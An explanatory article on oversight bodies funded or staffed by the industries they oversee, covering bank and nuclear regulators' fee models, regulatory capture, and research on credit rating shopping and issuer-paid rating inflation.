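# Oversight bodies funded or staffed by the industry they oversee

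## What does it mean for an industry to fund or staff its own overseer?

An overseer is a public or private body that inspects, rates, certifies, audits or disciplines others. Many overseers depend on money from the firms they judge, and some borrow those firms' employees or give them board seats. Credit rating agencies, company auditors, bank supervisors, the US drug regulator and the engineers who certify aircraft all work under some version of this arrangement. The money or the people could bias the overseer's judgment towards the firm. How serious this risk is depends on details that the term "industry-funded" doesn't specify.

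A mandatory levy is a charge that a law or rule requires a firm to pay, whatever its overseer decides about it. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, supervises national banks and charges them twice a year. Under its *Calendar Year 2026 Fees and Assessments Structure*, the OCC calculates the charge largely from a bank's own reports, gives at least seven business days' notice, and draws the money from the bank's account on March 31 and September 30. Supervisors rate banks from 1 (best) to 5. A rating of 3 raises the charge by 50 percent, and a 4 or 5 doubles it. A bank must pay even if it thinks its examiner is unfair.

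When a company wants to sell bonds, investors look for a credit rating. Under the issuer-pays model, the company pays the agency that rates its bonds, and if it expects a harsh rating from one agency, it can go to another. The agency's fee is discretionary revenue, meaning income that the payer can lawfully withhold, reduce or move to a rival. The company also has a selection right, the power to choose, replace or decline to renew its overseer.

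The bank can, however, stop paying the OCC by swapping its national charter for a state one. If it leaves in the first three months of a billing period, it also gets half of that period's assessment back. *Regardless of who leads it, OCC has inherent conflict of interest*, an opinion article in American Banker, emphasizes this exit. *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019), from Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists funding among the risks to independence because a regulator may feel pressure to attract and retain banks. The levy is therefore mandatory only while the bank keeps its national charter. Changing charters is still harder than changing rating agencies, and this is the main difference between the two payers.

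### Four arrangements

Some clients hire their own overseer. A bond issuer hires a rating agency and a listed company hires an audit firm, both under private contracts for which other firms compete. The overseer sells its judgment, but the people who rely on that judgment, mainly investors, usually do not pay for it.

A regulator funded by fees is a public agency that has legal powers and charges firms for reviewing or supervising them. These charges, called user fees, may pay for a specific piece of work or for general upkeep. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors and nuclear materials in the United States, sets both kinds in its *Fee Schedules* (2026). For fiscal 2026, it planned to collect $188.2 million for specific services such as licensing and inspections, and $630.6 million in annual fees. The US Food and Drug Administration also charges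 user fees, on terms it negotiates with drug companies.

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that makes and enforces rules for an industry whose members fund and help govern it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for American brokerage firms, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

Delegated certification is the most extreme form of industry staffing. A regulator authorizes a manufacturer's employees, or a private body, to determine whether products meet its rules. In aviation, an engineer employed by the aircraft maker may do this on the regulator's behalf. A conflict of interest can arise even without a fee, because the manufacturer pays the engineer's salary, controls promotions and employs the engineer's colleagues.

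### Five levers

Complaints about these bodies tend to conflate five questions: who pays the overseer, who chooses it, who can end or renew its funding, who sets its targets, and who supplies its staff and information. The answers can differ within a single agency.

Who pays is the easiest thing to find out, but we can learn rather little from it alone. Reactor operators and other licensees pay most of the NRC's costs, but Congress decides how much the agency may spend. At the OCC, the Comptroller, who heads the agency, decides. The U.S. Code's *Funding of Office* (2024) provision lets the Comptroller collect whatever assessment he or she "determines is necessary or appropriate" for the office's work. Reactor operators and banks don't choose their inspectors, whereas bond issuers choose their rating agencies and audit clients choose their auditors, within whatever limits the law sets.

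An industry that funds its overseer does not necessarily control the next payment. When the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator of financial firms' conduct, consulted on its charges for 2026/27, it received nine responses. It refused a request to defer a rise in minimum fees, but it stopped charging general insurance distributors for a project unrelated to them after a trade body questioned the charge (FCA, 2026). Firms can contest the fees, sometimes successfully, but they cannot cancel them. Reserves also make an overseer less dependent on any one payer. The OCC had a net position of about $1.77 billion in September 2025, against spending commitments of $1.30 billion over the preceding year, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal 2027. An overseer with reserves that large has less to fear from one bank leaving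 than an audit firm has from losing its largest client.

Performance targets get less attention than they deserve. The OCC aims to have 90 percent of its banks hold an overall rating of 1 or 2, and reported 93 percent for 2025. Its own examiners give those ratings, so each downgrade from 2 to 3 worsens the agency's result against its own target. The OCC explains the target as a sign of a sound banking system and puts its main emphasis on accurate ratings. That is a fair defence, but the target still creates an incentive to be lenient. The surcharge on poorly rated banks creates the opposite incentive, because a downgrade brings in more money unless the bank leaves the OCC's supervision. Knowing what share of the OCC's funding comes from banks is not enough to work out the net effect.

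An executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 calls for fixed deadlines on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decisions and for caps on its service fees to enforce them. The commission adopted the caps in its 2026 fee rule and left the deadlines to a later rule. The caps cover requested work that ends in a final safety evaluation, so the commission eventually stops earning fees on a review that runs long. *NIA Public Comments*, from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which generally supports reform of the commission's fees, raised legal and policy concerns about the caps and disputed that they would make licensing more efficient. The White House is using the fee system to press the commission to work faster, although the licensees who pay the fees did not set the target.

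The remaining way an industry can influence its overseer is through people and information. The GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) names several threats to bank regulators' independence besides funding: regulators depend on firms for data and specialized knowledge, staff move between agency and industry, and examiners can come to share the outlook of the bankers they meet every week. A regulator funded wholly by taxpayers would face all of these threats too.

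| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the overseer | Who can end or renew the money | Who sets the targets | Who supplies staff and information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer hired by its client (rating agencies, company auditors) | The client | The client | The client | The overseer's managers, within professional or legal standards | The overseer supplies staff; the client supplies much of the information |
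| Regulator funded by fees (OCC, NRC, FCA) | Firms, through levies and user fees | The law, though some firms can change regulator | The legislature, or the regulator itself under a standing law | The legislature, the executive or the agency; sometimes after talks with industry | The agency employs the staff, some of them from industry; firms supply much of the data |
| SRO (FINRA) | Member firms | The law, which obliges most firms to join | The SRO's board, subject to a government regulator | The board, on which industry has seats, and the government regulator | The SRO employs the staff; members supply data and some governors |
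| Delegated certification (aircraft) | The manufacturer, as employer | The manufacturer puts people forward; the regulator grants the authority | The manufacturer controls salaries; the regulator can withdraw the authority | The regulator sets safety rules; the manufacturer sets schedules | The manufacturer supplies nearly all of both |

A client that hires its own overseer holds the first three levers at once, which is why rating agencies and auditors attract so much suspicion. In delegated certification, the manufacturer's strength lies instead in staff and information. Fee-funded regulators are a mixed case, and a reader can infer less about them from a high share of industry funding than about any of the others.

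### Why legislatures send the bill to industry

Regulators commonly get most of their funding from the industries they oversee. The OCC gets about 94 percent of its funding from assessments on banks and most of the rest from interest on Treasury securities. It receives no congressional appropriations. The NRC planned to recover $818.8 million of a $971.5 million budget, or about 84 percent, in fees. The FCA put its funding requirement for 2026/27 at £788.9 million. Firms pay £716.5 million of this, about 91 percent, and retained penalties cover the other £72.4 million, so fines on some firms reduce the fees charged to others. The FCA's fee-payers include twelve credit rating agencies, which are themselves overseers paid by those they rate. The Congressional Research Service (2017) found that the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission were the only federal financial regulators whose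 budgets Congress set. The others set their own budgets and drew mostly on fees or other revenue.

The oldest argument for having an industry fund its overseer is that those who cause or benefit from the overseer's work should pay for it. A 1952 US law encourages federal agencies to recover the cost of services from the identifiable recipients, and a later statute requires the NRC to recover approximately all of its budget apart from listed exclusions. Taxpayers cover the exclusions, which show the limits of the principle. They include $13.7 million for fees that nonprofit educational institutions do not pay, $10.4 million for costs not recovered from small entities, and $14.4 million for general homeland security work that has no particular customer.

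Fees can also free an agency from the yearly budget process. The OCC doesn't need an annual vote to fund its examiners, and it can adjust its own fees. In September 2025, it cut its general rates by 30 percent on a bank's first $40 billion of assets and by 22 percent on assets above that, and it kept the new rates for 2026 (OCC, 2025).

Regulators also need expertise, which is scarce and expensive. Staff pay and benefits made up about three quarters of the OCC's spending in fiscal 2025, and the NRC charges $337 an hour for professional time, including overheads. People who can judge a reactor design or a bank's trading book mostly learned to do so in the industry or could earn a living there, and the GAO warns that heavy restrictions on holdings and careers shrink the pool of talent a regulator can hire from. Steady fee income helps an agency compete for these people. If the agency delegates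 the work instead, it doesn't have to hire them, but they stay on the manufacturer's payroll.

Taxpayer funding is not neutral either. A legislature that votes on the budget each year can cut the funding of an agency whose decisions annoy its members or their supporters, without changing the agency's legal powers. The NRC faces some of this pressure even though licensees pay most of its costs. Its budget for the fiscal year that began on October 1, 2025 did not become law until January 23, 2026. The commission expected to have about 121 fewer staff in direct mission work than the year before, mainly because of resignations, many of them under a federal programme that encouraged civil servants to leave. Congress also ordered a lower hourly rate for applicants with advanced reactor designs, a political choice that favoured one part of the industry and moved $19.4 million of the agency's costs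 from fees to taxpayers.

An agency that doesn't depend on appropriations is still subject to politics. The OCC expected its workforce to fall by about a fifth between fiscal 2025 and 2026, from 3,482 to 2,767 full-time equivalents, and it lists "reducing regulatory burden" as the first of its four priorities. Fee income alone cannot explain why that priority comes first, because the agency had the same kind of funding when its priorities were different.

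### Capture, bias and the missing comparison

Capture is a lasting shift in an overseer's decisions towards the firms it oversees and away from the people it exists to protect. Most scholarly definitions also specify a cause. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) requires that the industry intend the shift and act to bring it about, and the GAO's definition likewise refers to actions by the interested parties. On this stricter view, a rule that suits the industry does not by itself prove capture, because the benefit might be an accident or a side effect of a sensible rule.

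Carpenter and Moss require three things for a diagnosis of capture: an account of the public interest specific enough to be shown wrong, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry sought the move and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Few accusations meet this standard. Their best illustration is a letter of 1892 in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the first federal railroad commission, because the commission would in time come round to "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one interested observer expected capture, though generations of scholars have quoted it as proof that capture happened.

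Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with an entirely new policy and agency, which is a reason to abolish or replace the overseer. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than having none, so the overseer is worth repairing. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common.

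Bias, in the narrower sense used here to judge funding, is the difference between what an overseer decides and what the same overseer would have decided under other funding. Suppose an examiner gives a bank a 2. If the same examiner, with the same file and the same law, would have given it a 3 on a salary from general taxation, the funding has biased the rating by one grade, even if no one intended it. Bias can also make an overseer too severe or lead it to overreach. For example, the American Banker article suggests that an agency funded by fees has a reason to read its legal authority broadly, so that it can oversee new kinds of firm.

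An examiner works under one funding system at a time, so nobody sees the rating the same examiner would have given under another. Researchers have to compare different agencies, or one agency before and after a reform, and these differ in more than funding. Agencies funded in different ways often have different powers and staff, and answer to different politicians. Firms that can choose their overseer may choose the lenient one, so the firms it oversees may differ from those overseen by other agencies. Legislatures tend to change an agency's funding after a scandal or a backlog, and to change much else at the same time.

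American banking partly avoids this problem. State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and for some of them the law makes the two take turns at fixed intervals. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation, whose timing the bank does not choose, to compare how the two treat the same bank. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. This is strong evidence that a bank's rating depends on who supervises it, but much weaker evidence about the effect of funding, because state and federal supervisors differ more broadly in institutional design and incentives. The previous year's version of the paper (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) attributed some of the differences in leniency to capture by local industry and some to the characteristics of the supervisory staff.

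Firms can also influence an overseer by means other than its budget. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, covered severe enforcement actions by three federal bank regulators and estimated that lobbying cuts a bank's probability of receiving one by 44.7 percent. That estimate is quite uncertain, because banks that lobby may differ from banks that don't in ways that statistical controls miss. But if lobbying has even part of this effect, a study that compares agencies by their funding and leaves out lobbying could attribute leniency to fees when lobbying caused it.

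## How can bond issuers shop for a better credit rating?

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a company or government is to repay its bonds. The three largest agencies are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Each gives its opinion as a grade. S&P's grades run from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A and BBB to the speculative grades. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into steps called notches, so BBB+ is one notch above BBB. Bonds rated BBB− or higher count as investment grade.

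An issuer can show a planned bond to several agencies and get a preliminary opinion, or indicative rating, from each before deciding which to hire. The agencies it hires complete their analysis, publish their ratings and collect an initial fee, then an annual fee for as long as the bond is outstanding. An agency it turns away typically gets nothing, and investors may never learn that agency's opinion. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, who acknowledged in 2008 that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and that the market doesn't know which agencies saw a deal without being hired.

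### Why issuers came to pay

John Moody charged investors for his ratings when he started in 1909, and the industry kept that model for about sixty years. The economist Lawrence White told the US Senate that the major agencies switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, though three smaller American agencies still charged investors when he testified (White (2009)).

The usual explanation for the switch from charging investors to charging issuers is free riding. Photocopiers made ratings even easier to share, and investors who could borrow a ratings manual had little reason to subscribe. Issuers also had more reason to pay for ratings after the Penn Central railroad's failure in 1970 made lenders nervous. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, compare the two systems in a formal model and find that charging investors is efficient if the agency can stop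 free riding, but that otherwise the market produces too little information about bonds.

Investors who pay for ratings also have a stake in them. In *Credit Rating Agencies*, a defence of the issuer-pays model, Mandel (2020) points out that investors gain from a harsh rating before they buy a bond, because it lowers the price. Once they own the bond, they would rather the agency delay any downgrade, because a downgrade would make their portfolios look worse.

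Government rules give issuers a further reason to want high ratings. According to White, American regulators have relied on the agencies to judge the safety of bonds since the 1930s, using the ratings to restrict what banks and other financial institutions may hold. In 1975 the SEC created an official category of agencies whose ratings counted for regulatory purposes. It admitted only four more firms over the next 25 years, without publishing criteria, and mergers cut the total back to the original three by the end of 2000, according to a history from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University.

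If insurers must set aside extra capital for bonds rated below investment grade, a bond that slips from BBB− to BB+ loses some of its buyers, even if nobody learns anything new about the borrower. The issuer will therefore pay for the higher grade whether or not it is accurate. Congress told federal agencies in 2010 to remove references to ratings from their rules, but some rules still refer to them. When the Federal Reserve set up a facility to buy corporate bonds in 2020, for instance, its rules referred to the major agencies' ratings.

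Issuers began paying the rating agencies in the early 1970s, but more than thirty years passed before the agencies discredited themselves by giving high grades to securities backed by risky mortgages. A theory that blames the issuer-pays model for that failure has to explain the delay.

### Inflation without a lenient agency

Rating shopping means seeking several ratings and publishing only the most favourable. It can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest.

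Suppose a bond's true quality is BBB, and two agencies rate it independently, each equally likely to rate it one notch too high or one notch too low. Each agency is right on average, but the issuer publishes only the higher rating. Both ratings are too low only a quarter of the time, so the published rating is BBB+ three quarters of the time and BBB- the rest, which makes it half a notch too high on average.

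Real errors come in more than two sizes, so suppose they follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one notch, and that the agencies err independently. The higher of two ratings equals their average plus half the gap between them. Since the errors average zero, the higher rating overstates the bond's quality, on average, by half the average gap. The average gap is 2/√π, or 1.13 notches, so the average overstatement is 1/√π, or 0.56 notches. With three agencies, the highest rating overstates quality by an average of 3/(2√π), or 0.85 notches. The average overstatement is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors.

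| Agencies consulted | Chance that the best opinion is too high | Average overstatement, spread of half a notch | Spread of one notch | Spread of two notches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.42 | 0.85 | 1.69 |

Shopping can inflate published ratings even if no analyst at any of the three agencies biases a rating and the average of all their opinions, published and unpublished, is correct. The inflation then comes entirely from the issuer's choice of which opinion to publish. It would be just as large if taxpayers paid the agencies and issuers kept that choice, but it would disappear if issuers paid for every rating and had to publish them all.

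The arithmetic holds only if the agencies' errors are independent. If the agencies work from similar data, their errors will be correlated, and issuers will have less disagreement to exploit. With a correlation of 0.5, the overstatement falls to 0.40 notches for two agencies and 0.60 for three. A shared error, such as too low a forecast of mortgage defaults, can inflate every rating even if issuers do not shop.

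In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp proposed a reason why ratings shopping became important so late. In their model, agencies issue unbiased forecasts and issuers choose which to publish, so published ratings are more inflated when agencies disagree more. Disagreement grows with the complexity of the asset. Competent analysts will mostly agree about a simple bond from a familiar company, so an issuer gains little from a second opinion. They disagree much more about a security that pools thousands of mortgages and divides the payments into slices, or tranches, of different risk. The incentive to shop could therefore stay weak for decades and become important only when issuers began to sell such products in bulk. The argument assumes that investors take the published rating at face value. Investors who understood that they were seeing the best of several opinions would discount it.

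### When the agency shades its opinion

Shopping by issuers is different from catering, in which an agency shades its own rating upwards to win or keep business. The two are easy to confuse because both depend on the issuer's power to choose the agency. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) cites a press report that Moody's share of ratings on commercial mortgage deals fell from 75 percent to 25 percent after it raised its standards. The issuers who left were shopping, and Moody's would have been catering if it had then relaxed its standards to win them back.

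Rating agencies usually reply that their reputation is worth more than any one fee. Bolton and colleagues built a model to test when that is true. In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults and a bad one sometimes does. The agency sets a fee, receives a private signal of the investment's quality that is usually correct, and proposes a rating. The issuer buys the rating only if it is favourable, so the agency earns nothing from an honest bad report. Sophisticated investors understand these incentives, while trusting investors believe whatever the agency publishes. If the agency rates an investment as good despite a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency's ratings from then on.

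The agency inflates a rating whenever its fee exceeds the expected cost of being caught. That cost is the chance that its bad signal is right, times the chance that a bad investment defaults, times the future profits it would lose. Suppose the fee is $1 million, the lost profits would be $20 million, the signal is right 90 percent of the time, and one bad investment in ten defaults. The expected cost is then 0.9 × 0.1 × $20 million, or $1.8 million, so the agency stays honest. In a boom, perhaps only one bad investment in 25 defaults, which lowers the expected cost to $0.72 million, so the agency inflates the rating.

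In Bolton and colleagues' model, booms also bring in more trusting investors, which raises the fee that an agency can charge for a favourable rating. The model thus offers another explanation for the timing. The incentive to inflate ratings was always there, but it outweighed the fear of discovery only when defaults were rare and buyers were careless. The model favours the reputation argument by assuming that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, which Bolton and colleagues concede is somewhat extreme. Reputation is a weaker restraint on an agency that can plausibly blame a default on bad luck.

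In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) instead let the agency's reputation change with its record. They find that reputation disciplines an agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. An agency that earns most of its income from ordinary corporate bonds would risk all of that income by inflating the rating of one mortgage deal. Once complex products are a major source of income, the agency is too lax at least some of the time, and it always inflates ratings when its reputation is good enough. It can spend years building trust with accurate ratings and then exploit that trust, so a long clean record is less reassuring than it seems. However, the model includes only one agency, so it cannot show the effect of competition.

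Economists disagree about whether reputation keeps ratings sound. In an earlier model, in *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley find that it does, and they suspect regulators' reliance on ratings instead. Their model still has some distortion because the buyer of a rating need not reveal it. Shopping can therefore occur even under assumptions that rule out catering, so it is harder to dismiss than catering.

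### Why a second agency can make things worse

Bolton and colleagues find that one honest rating agency gives a better outcome than two, although more competition would normally be the remedy for an industry with three dominant firms and very high profits. If each agency's signal is right 80 percent of the time, one agency will mistake a bad investment for a good one 20 percent of the time. With two independent agencies, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 36 percent, and the issuer needs only one favourable report to sell to trusting investors. The issuer suppresses the second opinion when it is unfavourable, which is when it would be most useful to them.

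In the model, competition might make rating agencies more honest. A second favourable rating is worth less to an issuer than the first, so two agencies charge lower fees than one and have less to gain from lying. Having two agencies is better if this keeps them honest where a single agency would inflate its ratings. But competing agencies also have smaller future profits to lose. In a simple two-period version of the model, these effects cancel out, so competition makes the agencies no more honest and still lets issuers shop. Because the game is so short, this result is stronger evidence that competition might not help than that it never does.

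An agency can compete without the issuer's consent by publishing an unsolicited rating, which is one the issuer never requested. Fulghieri and his co-authors (2013) show that unfavourable unsolicited ratings can improve an agency's reputation by demonstrating that it resists inflating ratings, and that under certain conditions they lead to stricter standards. Bolton and colleagues say such ratings are extremely rare in practice.

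Shopping and catering also need different remedies. In 2008 the three big agencies agreed with Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, to charge issuers of certain mortgage securities for their preliminary work, whatever rating resulted. In Bolton and colleagues' model, full payment in advance stops catering, because the agency earns the same whether its report is good or bad. It doesn't stop shopping, because the issuer can still withhold a bad report. To stop shopping too, the agencies would have to disclose every rating an issuer had paid for. Advance payment probably wouldn't fully stop catering to issuers who come back every few weeks, because they can reward a lenient agency with the next deal. An agency paid in advance may also put less effort into its analysis, so Bolton and colleagues would add some oversight of its methods.

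An issuer can also change the bond instead of the agency. After receiving a poor opinion on a pool of loans, it can split off a senior tranche, which gets paid first, and adjust the split until that tranche just qualifies for the grade the issuer wants. Bolton and colleagues treat this as another form of shopping. In their model, the issuer redesigns the bond only to sell to investors who trust the grade. Their conclusion that the redesign is pure waste depends on their assumption, in this part of the model, that all investors are trusting.

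### Can investors correct for shopping?

The strongest counterargument is that investors know about ratings shopping and can adjust for it. If all buyers know that a published rating is the better of two, they can subtract 0.56 notches and pay the right price. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (2019) provides some evidence that they do something similar, finding that investors demand higher yields on corporate bonds with upward-biased ratings. Mandel adds that most buyers want ratings from several agencies and distrust a bond with only one. Publishing more ratings reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the worked example, an issuer that consults three agencies and publishes the best two still overstates its quality by 0.42 notches on average, half as much as when it publishes only one.

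Sangiorgi and Spatt model a market in which all the agencies are honest and all the investors are rational. If investors can see which agencies an issuer has approached, shopping fails. When an issuer hides a rating that investors know it has, they assume the rating is the worst possible, so any issuer with a better one gains by publishing it, and eventually every rating comes out. But if the contacts are secret, investors who see a single published rating can't tell whether the issuer bought only one or bought two and hid the other.

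Investors who can't tell which issuers shopped can discount ratings only by the average inflation. Suppose half of all issuers consult one agency, and the other half consult two and publish the better result. Investors who subtract 0.28 notches from every rating will be right on average, but they will rate issuers that didn't shop 0.28 notches too low and issuers that shopped 0.28 notches too high. The discount also gives issuers that didn't shop a reason to start. Sangiorgi and Spatt find that issuers as a whole end up worse off because they pay for more ratings than anyone needs, while the agencies profit from the extra business. Some projects that would lose money get funding because the bad rating stays hidden. The SEC proposed in 2009 that issuers disclose their preliminary ratings, but it had not adopted the proposal when Sangiorgi and Spatt wrote in 2015.

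To discount ratings properly, then, investors need to know how many agencies the issuer consulted and how widely agencies disagree about that kind of bond. They also need an incentive to do so. Lynch (2009), in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*, argues that many investors cannot make the adjustment, particularly for complex securities. Bolton and colleagues suggest that even a professional investor, such as a pension fund manager, may rationally take ratings at face value if their pay barely depends on how the bonds perform.

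Regulations that rely on credit ratings treat an inflated rating the same as an accurate one. For example, an insurer allowed to hold any bond rated BBB− or above can hold one whose BBB− is inflated. If other investors have noticed the inflated rating and pushed up the bond's yield, the insurer may even prefer that bond, because it pays more than an accurately rated one and gets the same regulatory treatment.

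## Does being paid by issuers inflate credit ratings?

To isolate the effect of who pays, a researcher would ideally compare one agency's ratings of the same bonds when investors paid and when issuers paid. The American bond market came close to this in the 1970s. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P kept charging investors until July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment models.

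### When only Moody's charged issuers

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so its ratings serve as a benchmark, since a recession or a change in the quality of new bonds should have moved both agencies' ratings.

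Ratings rose by an average of about 20 percent of a category, according to a 2011 summary by Jiang and colleagues. That is equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. The higher ratings lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), which saved $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

S&P raised its ratings only where it could expect higher fees or where the borrower's credit was weaker. A change in S&P's methods in 1974 for reasons unrelated to its fees could explain a general rise in ratings, but it would be unlikely to favour the bonds on which S&P had the most to earn or the issuer had the most to gain.

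This study isolates the effect of payment better than any other study of ratings, but it shows that ratings rose, not that they became inflated. S&P's new ratings matched Moody's, and the comparison doesn't establish which level was closer to the true risk. S&P's earlier ratings may have been too harsh, because the investors who paid for them like to buy bonds cheaply. The comparison also covers only bonds rated by both agencies. If issuers who disliked S&P's opinion stopped buying it after 1974, some of the rise came from issuers shopping for ratings rather than from more lenient analysts.

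### AAA ratings before the 2008 crisis

The ratings that did the most damage in 2008 were on much more complicated products, such as collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO buys loans or bonds with money raised by selling tranches of different risk. The rating agency simulates how much of the pool might default, then calculates how large the safest tranche can be and still qualify for AAA. Investors accept lower interest on AAA debt, so the issuer wants that tranche to be as large as possible.

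*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) uses one major agency's data on 916 CDOs to compare the share of each CDO that the agency's model rated AAA with the share the agency approved. The paper's 2009 draft, which covers deals from 1997 to 2007, reports that the approved share was 12.1 percentage points larger on average, and that 84 percent of the adjustments were upward. The agency added the most to the weakest deals. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest AAA share under the model, it added 26.8 points to a share of 42.6 percent. In the top fifth, where the share was already 85.3 percent, it added almost nothing.

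Griffin and Tang found that the analysts' adjustments weren't explained by good reasons to override a model, such as an experienced CDO manager or insurance that the model leaves out. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered more severe downgrades later, the opposite of what one would expect if the analysts had been adding useful information.

The agency also departed from its own definition of AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default standard for AA. Accounting for both departures, Griffin and Tang estimate that the average AAA tranche had the protection of a BBB one. In their draft, they estimate the resulting overvaluation at about $86 billion across the sample.

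Issuers paid for all of these ratings, so the study has no comparison group with a different payer. It does show how an issuer could pressure a rating agency. The sale of a CDO usually depended on a minimum rating. The bank arranging the deal had free access to the agency's software, so it often knew the likely result before it asked for a rating. If they couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency.

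Mortgage-related products then failed on a large scale. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), by Benmelech and Dlugosz, finds that securities backed by home equity loans or first mortgages made up 64 percent of all downgrades of structured products in 2007 and 2008. CDOs backed by other asset-backed securities accounted for 42 percent of financial institutions' write-downs worldwide. By October 2008, Citigroup alone had lost $34.1 billion on them.

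S&P's president told Congress that month that virtually no one had anticipated what was happening to the housing market. A bad forecast probably explains many of the failed ratings, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same forecast. But it can't explain the adjustments Griffin and Tang found, because the agency made them on top of whatever its model predicted.

Later legal settlements provided some evidence of motive. S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion in February 2015, and Moody's agreed to pay $864 million in January 2017. Both acknowledged that they had not followed their own standards when rating these securities. According to the agreed facts, both also avoided downgrading failing assets because downgrades could hurt their business. These admissions link the leniency to revenue more directly than the statistics do, but they don't show how much of the inflation was due to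 concern for revenue.

Other studies compare clients by how much business they bring. He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found that agencies rated asset-backed securities from large issuers more optimistically, and Efing and Hau (2015) found the same for issuers that gave an agency more securitization work. Both results are consistent with agencies favouring their most valuable clients. However, large issuers may also hold different loans, disclose more information or know better how to design a deal around a rating model, so client size is a weaker test of whether issuer payment inflates ratings than the 1974 switch.

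### Paying the rater for consulting

Agencies sell services other than ratings, such as risk management advice and estimates of how a planned merger would affect a client's rating. In 2010 India's securities regulator required agencies to disclose which issuers bought such services and what share of each client's fees came from them. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) used the disclosures to study 7,083 Indian firms between 2010 and 2015, of which 473 bought consulting from an agency that rated them.

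After an adjustment for industry, consulting clients' ratings were about three notches higher than other firms'. Most of this gap arose because strong companies buy more consulting. About 31 percent of the AAA observations involved a consulting client, against less than 1 percent of those below investment grade. To account for this, Baghai and Becker compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same firm in the same year. The agency that sold the firm consulting rated it 0.3 notches higher than the others did, about a tenth of the original gap.

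The remaining gap grew with the amount a client paid and was largest near grades that matter to regulators and lenders, such as BBB−. Firms that paid for consulting also defaulted more often within a year than other firms with the same rating. This suggests that the higher ratings were undeserved, which the evidence from the 1970s did not show.

These results could still arise without any analyst giving in to pressure, if firms give their consulting work to whichever agency already rates them most highly. That agency will tend to have overestimated the firm, so such firms will have higher ratings from the agencies they hire and will default more often than those ratings imply. Comparing different agencies' ratings of the same firm controls for differences between firms, but not for how the firm chose its consultant. Baghai and Becker also find the link with consulting fees paid a year earlier,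 which makes this explanation slightly less likely, but a firm can favour the same agency for years.

Baghai and Becker mention an American study by Butler and Cornaggia (2012) that found no statistically significant link between the fee for a rating and the rating itself. The study had a small sample and wide margins of error, so it cannot rule out an effect. Consulting may also matter more than the basic rating fee, because an issuer can expand or cancel consulting much more easily.

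### When a downgrade costs the client money

An agency can also favour a client by leaving an old rating in place. Researchers can measure what a downgrade would cost the client when a loan contract ties the interest rate to the borrower's credit rating. In 2005, for example, Disney arranged a $2.25 billion credit facility of this kind. A downgrade from A+ to A would not have changed its interest rate, but a further downgrade to A− would have added one basis point, or up to about $225,000 a year. That added interest gave the agency a reason to worry about upsetting Disney that it did not have with the first downgrade.

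In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana studied 1,988 loans whose interest rates rise if the borrower is downgraded. The loans were made to 510 borrowers between 2000 and 2016. In an average quarter, the chance of a downgrade was about 2.6 percent. When the cost of a downgrade to the borrower was higher by one standard deviation (about 12 basis points), the chance was 0.67 percentage points lower, a reduction of roughly one-fourth. Among borrowers that the agencies eventually downgraded, the same increase in cost was associated with a 155-day delay.

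Ratings shopping can't easily explain this effect, because the borrower had already chosen its agency. The effect also appears within a single loan, as the borrower moves between steps that cost more and steps that cost less, and it is larger there, at 1.43 percentage points. It therefore can't be due only to confident borrowers accepting contracts with steeper penalties. Agencies were more reluctant to downgrade when their own rating determined the interest rate, and when the client was likely to be more profitable. Herpfer and Maturana found no such pattern for loans that tied interest to accounting ratios instead of ratings.

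Commodity prices fell by about half between mid-2014 and the end of 2015, and everyone could see that oil and mining companies were in trouble. Agencies still concentrated their downgrades on the companies for which a downgrade would cost less, which is evidence against the explanation that borrowers with more to lose simply hide bad news better.

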